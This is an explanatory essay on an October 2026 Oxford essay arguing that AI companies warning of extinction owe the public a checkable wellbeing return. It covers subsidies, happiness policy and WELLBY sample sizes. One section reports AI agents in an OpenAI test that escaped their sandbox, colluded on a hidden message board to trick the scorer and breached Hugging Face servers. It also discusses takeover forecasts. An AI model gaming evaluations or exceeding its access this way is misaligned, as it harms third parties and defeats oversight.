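# What AI companies owe the public: the October 2026 essay by Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter

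## The October 2026 essay and the warnings it answered

*AI's existential crisis*, by Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter (2026), is an essay about what the public may ask of companies that build artificial intelligence. The University of Oxford published it on its news pages on 20 October 2026 as an "Expert Comment". Mittelstadt is Professor of Data Ethics and Policy and Wachter is Professor of Technology and Regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the university that studies digital technology and society.

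According to the university's one-sentence summary, the essay argues that AI companies are warning of existential risks from their own technology, and that the public that "funds and fuels" this technology should demand more than promises of economic growth. This account relies on that summary and on Mittelstadt and Wachter's longer writings of June and July 2026.

The thesis combines a claim about money with a claim about danger, and people often accept only one of them. Someone could agree that taxpayers deserve a return on what they put into AI but think the talk of extinction is nonsense, or worry a great deal about extinction without caring who paid for the data centres.

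Before they took up AI companies' warnings, Mittelstadt and Wachter had written about the public's financial stake in those companies. *Rethinking EU AI policy*, a working paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) that they summarised in June, called the public a shareholder of AI companies "in all but name". Wachter made the same case in *Computer Weekly* on 8 July, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's press listing, *How public opinion is turning against AI*. The working paper also discussed danger, but in general terms. Its abstract, reprinted in an Oxford seminar notice, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy*, mentions "severe and highly uncertain risks" from general-purpose AI but not extinction. By October extinction was in the headlines, and Mittelstadt and Wachter built their new essay around the companies' own warnings.

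### Existential risk and frontier AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally bad and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The definition includes lost prospects because people could survive a catastrophe and never recover from it. Adam Bales, an Oxford philosopher who has written on catastrophe from AI, borrows the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the standard example.

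This is a high standard. A pandemic that killed many millions would not meet it if the survivors could rebuild, and neither would a cyberattack that cost the world hundreds of billions of dollars.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term covers different models over time, since the best model of one year is usually unremarkable a year or two later. A warning about frontier AI may therefore concern systems that people already use or systems that nobody has built yet.

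### Before 2026

Company leaders had talked about extinction for years. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Dario Amodei of Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence public statement along with hundreds of other researchers and executives. They asked the world to make the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* dwells on how odd it was for them to voluntarily sign such a warning about their own product.

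In the same month, Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google, was giving his own warnings. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), both at Oxford, answered him in *No need to wait for the future*. They argued that the danger of AI was already here and likened the alarm over Hinton's remarks to science-fiction blockbusters.

Mittelstadt and Wachter did not come to the subject through fear of superintelligence. Their 2026 thesis doesn't require them to have changed their minds, because a person can hold a company to its claims about its own product without believing them.

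### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events that put extinction back in the news began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, on a set of cybersecurity problems. Some of the problems had no solution. One security specialist put the number at roughly 200 in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, which also gives the sequence of events.

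OpenAI had not given the agents internet access or any way to contact each other, but they got both by exploiting the company's research infrastructure. About 1,200 agents then used an unauthorised message board, posted some 70,000 messages and files, and coordinated several projects to trick the automated scorer. By 10 July one agent had found login credentials, exposed on the internet, for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It passed them to the others. An agent later combined the credentials with a series of software exploits so that it could run any code on several Hugging Face servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

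No one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains that they had divided up the work of learning how to cheat on the test, and the attack became part of that work.

Most of the detail comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, conducted the inquiry at OpenAI's invitation. The three investigators had too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They noticed no specific case of it lying to them, but Mother Jones quotes them admitting that they might have missed one. That reliance casts more doubt on the detailed claims about how the agents reasoned than on the break-in itself, which OpenAI acknowledged in its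 own report.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", promised tighter safeguards and slowed some of its research. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. But Amodei, who is among those who took the incident most seriously, said that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. People who found it alarming were worried about what more capable agents might do if they behaved the same way.

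A joint statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" also came out in July. Its signers included Amodei, his Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They said that industry, government and society might need the option to gain time to deal with emerging risks, and that competition makes this hard for any one company to do alone, according to *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, a Greek news report from Insider.gr.

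### Three statements in September

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then, briefly in 2026, at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build self-improving superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability and could keep making itself better.

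Coxon's most repeated line was that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints the posts, which contain no percentage. In that line, Coxon is reporting what other people believe. He added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and voice their fear in private, which an outsider has no good way to check.

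Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. Hubinger said of the chance that AI will kill all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

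Hubinger also wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low. He feared superintelligence that arises when AI systems build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His estimate is therefore about models more advanced than those of September 2026. It is a personal judgement, and his post includes no calculation to support it, but Prospect reports that Hinton called it "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September.

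Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. Mrinank Sharma, for example, quit Anthropic in February 2026, writing that the world was in peril (TheWrap). By the blogger paddo's count in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with about 1 million for Sharma's. According to paddo, Coxon's post spread further because this time people still employed at the companies agreed in public, including two more Anthropic researchers, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". That seems plausible, though the break-in at Hugging Face had presumably also made readers more willing to listen.

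The third statement came from the company's chief executive. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI and because the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He thought a swarm just as badly aligned but more capable could have done catastrophic damage, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thought this might cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with worse to follow if AI grew more powerful without safeguards.

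That forecast is dire, but it falls short of extinction, since by Ord's definition a captured internet would be a disaster from which people could recover. Amodei gave no probability for it and made it conditional on capabilities continuing to grow at the current rate. News reports tended to shorten the forecast. The summary line of Berkowitz's (2026) *Axios* report, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, included only the near end of the range, "as soon as six months from now".

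### Who gave which number

The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Press accounts seem to have started going wrong with this remark and Hubinger's figure. A columnist in The Irish Times wrote that Coxon himself put the probability of extinction at about 10 per cent and that Amodei had publicly agreed with the assessment. But Hubinger had given that figure, as "more than" 10 per cent, and Amodei had agreed with the general drift of Coxon's posts, which gave no probability.

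The summary at the top of paddo's blog post also confuses the deadlines. It has Hubinger putting the risk of extinction at over 10% "this decade", which combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to about 2036, while Coxon's "by the end of the decade" stops around 2030, so the summary puts the same risk into about four years instead of ten. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* had already reported the two men's statements separately on 9 September.

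Coxon's own statements only partly support Amodei's account of the resignation. Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reports that Amodei told CNN Coxon was criticising the pace of the whole industry, not singling out Anthropic. Coxon did say that Anthropic understood the stakes better than OpenAI, but he also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

I think most readers would grant the Oxford thesis's premise that AI companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, even without the 10 per cent figure. The 2023 statement is better evidence than Hubinger's remarks, which were his own views, or Amodei's September forecast, which falls short of the definition. Three heads of leading companies signed the statement, and it explicitly refers to extinction. Amodei's broad agreement with Coxon also supports the premise.

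### What the public might ask for

The remedies proposed in September concerned the pace of AI development and its oversight. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving model capabilities might be needed to prevent a global race. Amodei wanted outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with authoritarian governments. Altman agreed about pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*.

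Amodei opens his essay with the benefits he hopes AI will bring the public: cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, much faster economic growth, and a renaissance of democracy. These go well beyond growth, but his three-step plan has no penalty for a company whose technology fails to deliver them.

The Irish Times columnist, who doesn't believe the extinction story, is owed several thousand dollars by Anthropic as part of a $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it used illegally to train its models. Mostly joking, the columnist suggested that if the company has to pay that much for copying a book, it should pay considerably more for making people live under threat of annihilation. Mittelstadt and Wachter ask, seriously, what people who support a company may ask for in return if it says its product might kill everyone.

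## The argument that the public pays for AI and is owed a return

*Optimizing for happiness in EU technology policy* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest answer, written for the European Union. The co-authors are Daria Onitiu and the psychologist Netta Weinstein. It was a working paper in June, and Royal Society Open Science published it on 21 October, the day after the essay. Wachter's July article in Computer Weekly, *The public deserves socially beneficial technology in return for its AI investment*, is shorter and more personal.

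They do not number their steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. The public supports AI companies through direct, indirect and regulatory subsidies.
2. Governments seldom consult the public before they grant this support.
3. The public bears much of the risk of the technology.
4. In return, companies promise mainly economic growth, which need not reach the people who paid.
5. So companies owe the public a benefit that it can check.

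The benefit Mittelstadt and Wachter have in mind is happiness. A company would predict how its product will make people happier, and would be held accountable if that didn't happen.

### The three kinds of subsidy

A direct subsidy is public money given to a company as a grant, a loan on easy terms or a tax break. One example is the EU's InvestAI programme, which puts tax money into AI computing centres, research and start-ups.

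An indirect subsidy gives companies cheap or privileged access to public goods such as land, water, electricity or data. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would speed up building permits for data centres and ease their access to energy. In Britain, DeepMind and Palantir gained access to public health data to build systems for the National Health Service.

"Regulatory subsidy" is Wachter's term for weakened legal protections that lower a company's costs at others' expense. Her main example is the Digital Omnibus, an EU legislative package that amends digital rules to lighten the burden on companies. As proposed, it would make exceptions to data protection law for training AI models, narrow the definition of personal data and weaken protections against automated decisions. Removing a legal requirement takes no money from the treasury, but the company saves the cost of complying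 and the people whom the requirement protected lose a legal claim.

Wachter and colleagues use the word very broadly. They count almost any action or failure to act by policymakers that helps the AI industry while weakening people's rights or burdening the public. Their examples include competition authorities allowing mergers and the European Commission withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive.

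But a subsidy has to be measured against a baseline. A grant is compared with receiving no grant, and the repeal of a protection with the law before the repeal. When a bill never passed, it is hard to see what the public has lost, except a law that Wachter and colleagues would have liked. They could answer that AI creates new dangers, so people lose protection if the law doesn't change. That is plausible, but it makes the word "subsidy" depend on a judgment about what the law should be, and supporters of the Omnibus, who call it simplification, will disagree with that judgment. The argument is stronger when applied to money, public resources and protections that people actually had.

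### Perseus and the gods

Wachter and colleagues illustrate the subsidies with a Greek myth. Perseus gets the credit for killing the monster Medusa, but the gods equipped him. Hades gave him a cap of invisibility, Hermes winged shoes, Hephaestus a sword, and Athena a shield, a bag and advice. Wachter credits this reading to the writer Natalie Haynes. The founders of AI companies are likewise seen as self-made, although the state provided much of their equipment. In her July article, Wachter adds that Perseus later returned the gifts and gave Athena Medusa's head, which she wears on her armour.

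The comparison with Perseus works well as a point about credit but less well as a point about debt, because the gods chose to help him, knew what they were lending and got it back. Most of the public did not choose to help AI companies, and a company cannot return the water that cooled a data centre or the books its model has already learned from. But the gods could also have refused to help the next hero. Wachter and colleagues write that AI companies should fear losing "divine" favour, which here means future support that governments still control.

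### Who was asked, who bears the risk, and what companies promise

Governments rarely ask voters about a particular data centre or health-data contract, but the same is true of motorways, and most people accept that elected governments may decide such things. Wachter and colleagues doubt that representation is working here. They point to heavy lobbying and to people who move between technology companies and public office. Aura Salla, for example, was Meta's director of EU policy until 2023, entered the European Parliament in 2024, and since 2026 has been its rapporteur on the Digital Omnibus, responsible for steering the bill through. They also cite a study by Falkner, who found that the EU had consistently sided with platform companies over the public since 2022. This is decent evidence that companies have better access to policymakers than the public does, but not that voters would have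 said no if asked.

The June paper lists nine areas in which the dangers of AI are poorly understood or poorly regulated, including unemployment, lost skills, scams and dependence on chatbots. Companies also push everyday losses onto their customers. Microsoft's terms of service once described Copilot, an assistant that it marketed as a productivity tool, as being for "entertainment purposes". The terms also shield Microsoft from liability if Copilot's mistakes cost a user money. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have similar clauses. Investors can lose everything they put in too, but they chose to take that risk, and they profit if things go well.

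Wachter and colleagues read promotional material from IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several others to find out what the companies promise. The selling points were overwhelmingly economic. The companies promised the general public jobs, growth and quicker answers from businesses and government offices. Greater customer satisfaction was among the most common predictions.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the sample was not comprehensive and brochures for business customers naturally emphasize profit. Amodei's hopes for cures and a renaissance of democracy go far beyond anything in a brochure. But nobody can hold a company to a hope, so the fourth step would be easier to defend if it were limited to the claim that companies promise little that anyone could hold them to. EU legislators have not filled this gap. The thirteen laws and proposals that Wachter and colleagues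 reviewed contain fairly concrete duties to limit harm but only vague descriptions of the expected benefits.

Other critics have noticed the same emphasis on growth. In *AI Policy for Whom?*, Ericson, Carli and colleagues argue that major policies such as the EU's AI Act put growth and innovation ahead of justice and collective welfare. AI Now Institute's *Consulting the Record* similarly demands evidence in place of breezy claims about curing cancer. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), almost all economists' studies of AI concern its potential to raise productivity, and few examine what the higher productivity will be for.

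### From paying to being owed

So far these are factual claims about who pays, who decides, who is exposed and what companies say. Concluding that companies owe the public something also requires a moral principle. Wachter and colleagues draw on at least three without separating them. They want a fair "return on investment", they complain that nobody consulted the public, and they object that society carries the risks. Each principle would entitle the public to something different.

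Fair return is the idea that people who help a venture succeed should share in its success, roughly in proportion to their help. AI companies asked for much of the public's support, often through well-paid lobbyists, so it differs from mowing a neighbour's lawn unasked and then sending a bill. The objection that a gift creates no debt therefore fails for that support. It also fails for the text that companies scraped from the internet, since people didn't give that away.

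Under the principle of fair return, the public may ask for a share, but the principle doesn't require that share to take the form of happiness. Companies could instead provide it through tax, cheap services or equity. Tax is the obvious choice, but Wachter and colleagues reply that the biggest American companies have partly escaped it. The United States obtained an exemption for its multinationals from the 15% global minimum tax, and the EU dropped its plan for a digital tax in July 2025.

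Calculating a fair return also means counting what people already receive, and many people use chatbots without paying. Wachter dismisses this as access to "a technology of dubious value", but that assumes an answer to the question her proposed checks are meant to settle.

Consent would give the public a say beforehand, including the right to refuse, but it would not give anyone a benefit. A company could make everyone happier and still have wronged the patients whose records it used without permission. If voters approved an unconditional subsidy by referendum, they could not complain afterwards, on grounds of consent, that they got nothing for it. So the lack of consultation doesn't support the conclusion by itself. It does help explain why people should be able to check the benefit, since nobody can sensibly agree to a bargain with vague terms.

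Payment for imposed risk is a separate claim that does not depend on public funding. If a factory stores explosives next to a town, the owner owes the neighbours precautions, compensation if the explosives go off, and arguably something for having to live beside them, whether or not the town gave the factory a grant. Similarly, a company that built frontier AI entirely with private money would owe as much for the danger as a subsidised one.

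The people with a claim would change too. A farmer in Malawi who has never paid towards a European data centre has little or no claim to a return on the subsidy, but she is as exposed to human extinction as a taxpayer in Dublin and has the same claim to protection from it. Nobody would be left to pay or collect compensation after extinction, so the claim would be to precautions, and perhaps to payment in advance.

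Fair return is the most important of these principles to the Oxford argument because it is the only one that connects the subsidies to a benefit. It also explains why Wachter and colleagues want more than rules that make AI less harmful, since a harmless product might still provide no return to the people who paid for it.

But the June paper contains another principle that seems stronger, which is that policymakers have a mandate to act in the public's best interests. Someone who hands out other people's money should get something definite for them and be able to show that they received it. This explains the demand for checking much better than gratitude does. It also shifts primary responsibility for a bad bargain to the government that made it, and the company owes only what the government asked for.

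That works well for new support. It is harder to apply to support that governments have already given without conditions, but Wachter and colleagues want their requirement to cover companies that already benefit as well as new applicants. For past support, the public has to rely on the claim that it is owed a fair return, and a company can reasonably object that nobody asked for one at the time.

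### Is the public a shareholder?

Taken literally, the claim that the public is a shareholder "in all but name" is wrong. Shareholders own part of a company, can usually vote on who runs it, receive any dividends and can sell their shares. Taxpayers get none of this from AI companies, or from the farmers, film-makers and carmakers they also support, and few people think that paying tax entitles them to it.

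The comparison also makes the public's position sound better than it is. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, while the public's losses from a dangerous technology have no such limit. The public also has no votes or dividends, so it lacks more than the title of owner, which is all that "in all but name" suggests is missing.

Anthropic has to pay some writers for using their books. Those writers had a claim they could enforce by suing, because copyright law already gave them rights in the books. A household whose electricity bill rises when a data centre opens nearby has no comparable right.

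The best reply on behalf of Wachter and colleagues is that taxpayers gain a claim whenever a government writes one into the deal. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidised semiconductor factories, and companies that applied for $150 million or more had to submit plans to provide child care for their workers. Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *What the European Commission’s focus on AI industrial policy means* contrasts this with the European Chips Act, which attached no social or environmental conditions to its subsidies. Taxpayers usually lack a claim, then, because governments draft deals without one, and they could draft them differently. On this reading, "shareholder" means that the public's negotiators should bargain as an investor would. A child-care plan is a modest demand, much easier to meet than a happier population, but it shows that a government can attach social conditions to industrial subsidies.

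In June, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote in The New York Times that AI is a public resource and that the public should own half of it. Wachter and colleagues cite his article but do not ask for equity.

Their reply applies equally to farms and film studios. They could accept that and say that every subsidised industry should have to show what the public gets. They could also say that AI warrants special scrutiny, because almost everyone who has written something online has contributed to it, whereas hardly anyone contributes to a film studio except through taxes. AI's risks also reach people who never use it.

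### What changed after 2023

Wachter and Mittelstadt made two separate claims in their May 2023 essay. The first was a forecast that AI was not on a path towards machines that could surpass and supplant human intelligence, assuming such machines were possible at all. The second was that dwelling on imagined catastrophes diverts attention from harm that AI is already doing. Their examples were recruitment software that favours men, false answers that look convincing, and the water and energy that data centres consume.

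The forecast has held up poorly. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades and helped scientists design new viruses. The attack on Hugging Face, which no person ordered, came later. Machines have not supplanted human intelligence, but this record makes it hard to deny that they are on the path to doing so. Mittelstadt and Wachter have also changed how they describe the technology. In 2023 they emphasised how often ChatGPT's programming answers were wrong, but by 2026 they were calling AI a technology that can seemingly "replace or augment any type of human intellectual labour".

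The claim about attention still has defenders, and it could be right even though the forecast was wrong. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* blames the industry for setting the terms of the debate and journalists for being too easily awed. Shrishak, in *AI hype is steering EU policy off course*, describes an open letter that warned EU policymakers against technology executives' claims, which its signers considered tied to the executives' financial interests. AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence gets outsized attention while highly capable models already need governing.

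The 2026 writings seem closest to that middle position. Mittelstadt and Wachter still care most about harms that are already happening, and they repeat some of their earlier complaints. In 2023 they objected that the data needed to measure AI's environmental impact was not public, and in 2026 they object that EU rules let data centre operators keep their sustainability figures secret. But they now handle talk of extinction differently. In October 2026 they used it as a reason to look harder at what the public is paying for.

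Wachter also writes that she always believed AI could improve people's lives if the right laws were in place, but that she is less sure when she looks back over the past decade. She still thinks AI can be a force for good if companies deliberately design it to be.

### Whether the argument needs a view on extinction

None of the five steps depends on AI being able to kill people. Lost jobs, lost skills and scams are enough to show that the public bears much of the risk, and the subsidies are real either way. But the warnings put the companies in an awkward position. If their leaders mean what they say, they are exposing everybody to a terrible danger, and faster growth is a poor thing to offer in exchange. If they don't mean it, they are frightening the people they want a great deal of help from. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* points out that the companies calling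 for greater government responsibility are often the ones arguing for a huge expansion of data centres, at the expense of ordinary people's access to electricity and water.

A company might answer that it believes the warning and builds AI anyway because less careful rivals would otherwise build it first. This is a coherent answer to the charge of bad faith, but it doesn't address what the people exposed to the danger should receive, or whether they should have had a say.

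A reader can accept the whole case for a return without an opinion about extinction, but needs one to judge whether the return that Wachter and colleagues propose is anywhere near enough. If Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction is above 10 per cent within a decade, people would want that danger dealt with first, and a government that paid for faster development in exchange for a measurable rise in happiness would have made a very bad bargain. If the chance is negligible, a condition about wellbeing may be roughly the right thing to ask for.

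*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) brings these subjects together. It sets out a "post-growth" programme for AI, based on the view that economies should stop treating growth as their main aim. The programme includes a universal basic income, a job guarantee and a preference for AI tools over AI agents. The last is as much a safety measure as an economic one. Wachter and colleagues are less radical about growth and would keep it as a policy goal alongside happiness. Their six proposals cover subsidies, lawmaking, penalties, public awareness, product design and schools, and none is meant to keep a powerful AI system under human control.

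## The proposal to tie public support to people's wellbeing

According to Wachter and colleagues, EU technology policy aims both to protect fundamental rights and EU values and to promote innovation and free competition. They would keep these goals and add a third, happiness, which they treat as one part of wellbeing.

Wachter and colleagues prefer a new goal to stricter rules on risk because regulators can only reduce risks they can define. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires very large online platforms to limit certain risks to minors, but does not require them to promote minors' mental wellbeing. Many of the effects that worry Wachter and colleagues build up slowly across many products, so it is hard to write precise rules against them. Officials who ask whether people are happier might notice harms that nobody had thought to list.

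### What a company would have to do

A company applying for a new subsidy, or an extension of an old one, would submit a plan with its predictions about people's happiness and society's wellbeing. Ideally the plan would include the design specifications, the reasons for the design choices, the specific intended uses, the metrics for happiness, and the scientific evidence for all of these. The results would later be compared with the predictions. This is a form of conditionality, which makes public support depend on stated results and penalizes a company that doesn't deliver them.

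Wachter and colleagues want independent bodies or regulators to write the detailed rules of evidence, because companies would lobby to weaken them. They do not name the authority that would judge a plan or later check the results, or choose a metric or a minimum gain. They say they "intentionally left open" many questions of implementation, measurement and enforcement. The Institute for Ethics in AI notice for Wachter's seminar on 25 November includes the same demand for measurable predictions but no answers to these questions.

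The proposal is vaguest about the penalty. Wachter and colleagues discuss penalties mainly for harm. Regulators and judges could order a company to redesign a product that damages people's relationships, skills or freedom of choice. They could also impose steeper fines on a data centre operator that misreports its environmental impact, since its neighbours may lose access to nature. Neither measure covers a company that breaks its promise because its product makes nobody happier but harms nobody either, so a government would need a separate sanction. The government could refuse to extend the subsidy, which is easy to enforce but doesn't recover money the company has already spent.

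A government could also withhold part of a subsidy until the company had shown the predicted benefit. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for safety, in which an AI company would get a deposit back with interest after a set period if its model had caused no safety issues. Withholding part of the subsidy would put the burden of proof on the company, and the government would not have to sue. But a small rise in happiness is usually much harder to notice than a serious safety failure.

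The scheme suits grants, loans and cheap land better than regulatory subsidies. When the EU weakens a data protection rule, every company it covered benefits without applying, so officials have no application to refuse. Lawmakers could write the condition into the law, for instance by exempting only companies with an approved plan. The scheme needs some mechanism like this, but Wachter and colleagues do not propose one.

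Some of their other proposals need no subsidy. Public campaigns would encourage people to ask whether a technology will bring them closer to others, or help them master a skill without making them dependent on the technology. Designers would build products with happiness in mind but without paternalism. Wachter and colleagues reject, for example, a social networking app that forces its users to contact friends once a day. Schools would teach pupils about happiness, as schools in Delhi have done since 2018.

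### Self-determination theory

Wachter and colleagues take their account of happiness from self-determination theory, a theory of motivation associated mainly with psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. According to the theory, people have three innate psychological needs, and lasting happiness depends on meeting them.

Relatedness means having close ties with others, caring for them and feeling that they care in return. Feeling known and valued matters more than the number of ties. Wachter and colleagues also include a sense of connection to nature, so their argument covers data centres that take over green land.

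Competence means acting effectively. People feel it when they succeed at something difficult that they think is worth doing, so a life without challenges would not provide it. The opposite is learned helplessness, in which people who repeatedly face outcomes they cannot control may stop trying, even when they could change things.

Autonomy means acting from one's own will, which is different from independence. A patient who follows a doctor's orders because she wants to recover is acting autonomously. A hard-working executive who feels worthless without success may look independent and still lack autonomy.

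Large studies connect these needs with happiness. Wachter and colleagues cite a *World Happiness Report* analysis of 22 countries and regions, in which young adults with at least one close relationship were on average 16% more satisfied with their lives than those with none. Tay and Diener used polls from 123 countries and found that people with more autonomy were more satisfied and had more positive emotions, even after accounting for household income. A study of competence among workers whose jobs were being restructured found that those who felt able to cope had better wellbeing and more job satisfaction over time.

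This is good evidence that happy people tend to have close ties, feel capable and act willingly, but weaker evidence that these things make people happy. Most of it comes from surveys, and happy people may find it easier to make friends. Wachter and colleagues themselves cite a large review in which happiness often came before success at work and elsewhere. The experiments on helplessness do support a causal link between competence and wellbeing. Another article they cite, by Martela, Joshanloo and Krys, reports that autonomy goes with wellbeing across the world, but more strongly in wealthy and individualistic countries. That difference is less of a problem for an EU policy than for a global one. Weinstein, the psychologist among the co-authors, has published with Ryan, so this favourable account of the theory comes from people who work with it.

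For a subsidy, the harder question is how much a particular product changes any of the three, and nobody can work that out from a poll of 123 countries. The effect also depends on how people use it. A student who has a chatbot write her essay loses practice, while one who has it quiz her may gain some. This is a good reason to make companies name specific uses in their plans.

### How governments measure wellbeing

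Many governments already measure wellbeing, usually with a long list of indicators. Bhutan's index of Gross National Happiness covers nine areas, including time use, cultural diversity and living standards. Italy, Ireland and the UK combine people's own reports about their lives with measures of health, education, income and the environment. Wachter and colleagues cite these systems to show that happiness is already a goal of public policy, but they do not endorse any of them.

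The EU's current environmental action programme calls for a "wellbeing economy". But Urban and Tekin (2026), in *From green to clean to eco-social*, judge that wellbeing is "hardly at the forefront" of EU policy debate today.

A long list of aspects of wellbeing would work poorly in a contract, because a product might improve people's skills and worsen their relationships, and somebody would have to decide how much of one makes up for the other. The WELLBY avoids this because it uses only people's own ratings of how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. One WELLBY is one point on that scale for one person for one year. Two people who each gain half a point for a year also add up to one WELLBY.

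The British government uses WELLBYs in appraisal, which HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) defines as assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different ways to meet the government's objectives. The Treasury published its first guidance on valuing wellbeing in July 2021 (Hey, *Summary of HM Treasury's Green Book*, 2021), and the 2026 *Green Book* still has a section on it.

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper* explains how officials chose a price range for a WELLBY. They set the bottom to match, as closely as possible, the value the government already placed on a year of life in good health. They based the top on research into what people would pay for a change in life satisfaction. The central value is £13,000. The conversion is linear, so a rise in life satisfaction from 2 to 3 counts the same as a rise from 8 to 9, and one point for one person counts the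 same as a twentieth of a point for each of twenty people.

### What £100 million would have to buy

Wachter and colleagues do not set a monetary value for wellbeing or give a worked example, so the following illustration is not theirs. Suppose a government gives an AI company £100 million and wants wellbeing worth at least that much in return. At £13,000 per WELLBY, the company's product has to produce about 7,700 WELLBYs. It could do this by raising the life satisfaction of 154,000 people by an average of 0.05 points for a year. The £13,000 figure dates from 2021, and a higher value would lower the target. At £16,000 per WELLBY, the target would be 6,250 WELLBYs.

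To find out whether the product had worked, researchers could compare the people who use it with a similar group who don't. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

where d is the difference they hope to detect and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If the standard deviation is 2 points, which is an assumption, a difference of 0.05 requires about 25,000 people in each group, or 50,000 altogether. With a standard deviation of 1.5 they would need about 14,000 in each.

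Even the survey of 50,000 would only show whether the product had any effect. If the measured gain were 0.05 points, the margin of error would run from about 0.015 to 0.085, and the benefit could be worth from £30 million to £170 million. Officials could be fairly confident that the product had helped people but would not know whether the benefit justified the public money spent.

The survey has to be much larger when the same total benefit is spread across more people. Each row below has a total benefit of 7,700 WELLBYs and, again, a standard deviation of 2.

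| People who benefit | Average gain for one year | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 7,700 | 1 point | 63 |
| 15,400 | 0.5 points | 250 |
| 77,000 | 0.1 points | 6,300 |
| 154,000 | 0.05 points | 25,000 |
| 1.5 million | 0.005 points | 2.5 million |

The survey in the last row would need more users than the product has, so nobody could carry it out. The test therefore works much better for a product that helps a few people a lot, such as a speech aid for people who have lost their voices, than for a general-purpose chatbot.

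With a very popular product, the same survey is more useful for finding harm. If a chatbot lowered the life satisfaction of its 100 million users by 0.05 points, the loss would be 5 million WELLBYs a year, worth £65 billion, and a survey of 50,000 people would probably detect it. This is close to one of Wachter and colleagues' aims, since they describe happiness as a precautionary safeguard against the cumulative effects of AI. For a company with a huge audience, a government might do better to demand evidence that the product isn't making people noticeably less happy than proof that a particular grant has paid for itself.

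The Treasury also would not necessarily treat 7,700 WELLBYs as a pass mark. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* says that a project with a benefit-cost ratio below one is not automatically poor value for money. The subsidy might also bring in tax revenue or create jobs, and a fair account would include these.

A company could make the survey smaller by measuring one of the three needs instead of life satisfaction. If a tutoring program raised pupils' sense of competence by 0.3 points on a similar scale, with the same spread of answers, researchers would need only about 700 pupils in each group. But they would then have to assume that feeling more competent at mathematics improves a pupil's life by a particular amount.

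### Connecting the happiness to the product

Surveying more people doesn't correct for differences that existed between the two groups from the start. Lonely people may be more likely to use a companion chatbot, for instance, and a simple comparison would make it look as if the chatbot had caused loneliness that was already there. If a subsidised service opens in stages, researchers can avoid this problem by using a lottery to decide who gets it first and comparing those people with the ones still waiting. This works for a tutoring program or a health service, where the provider controls access. It works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, because people on the waiting list can use a competitor's.

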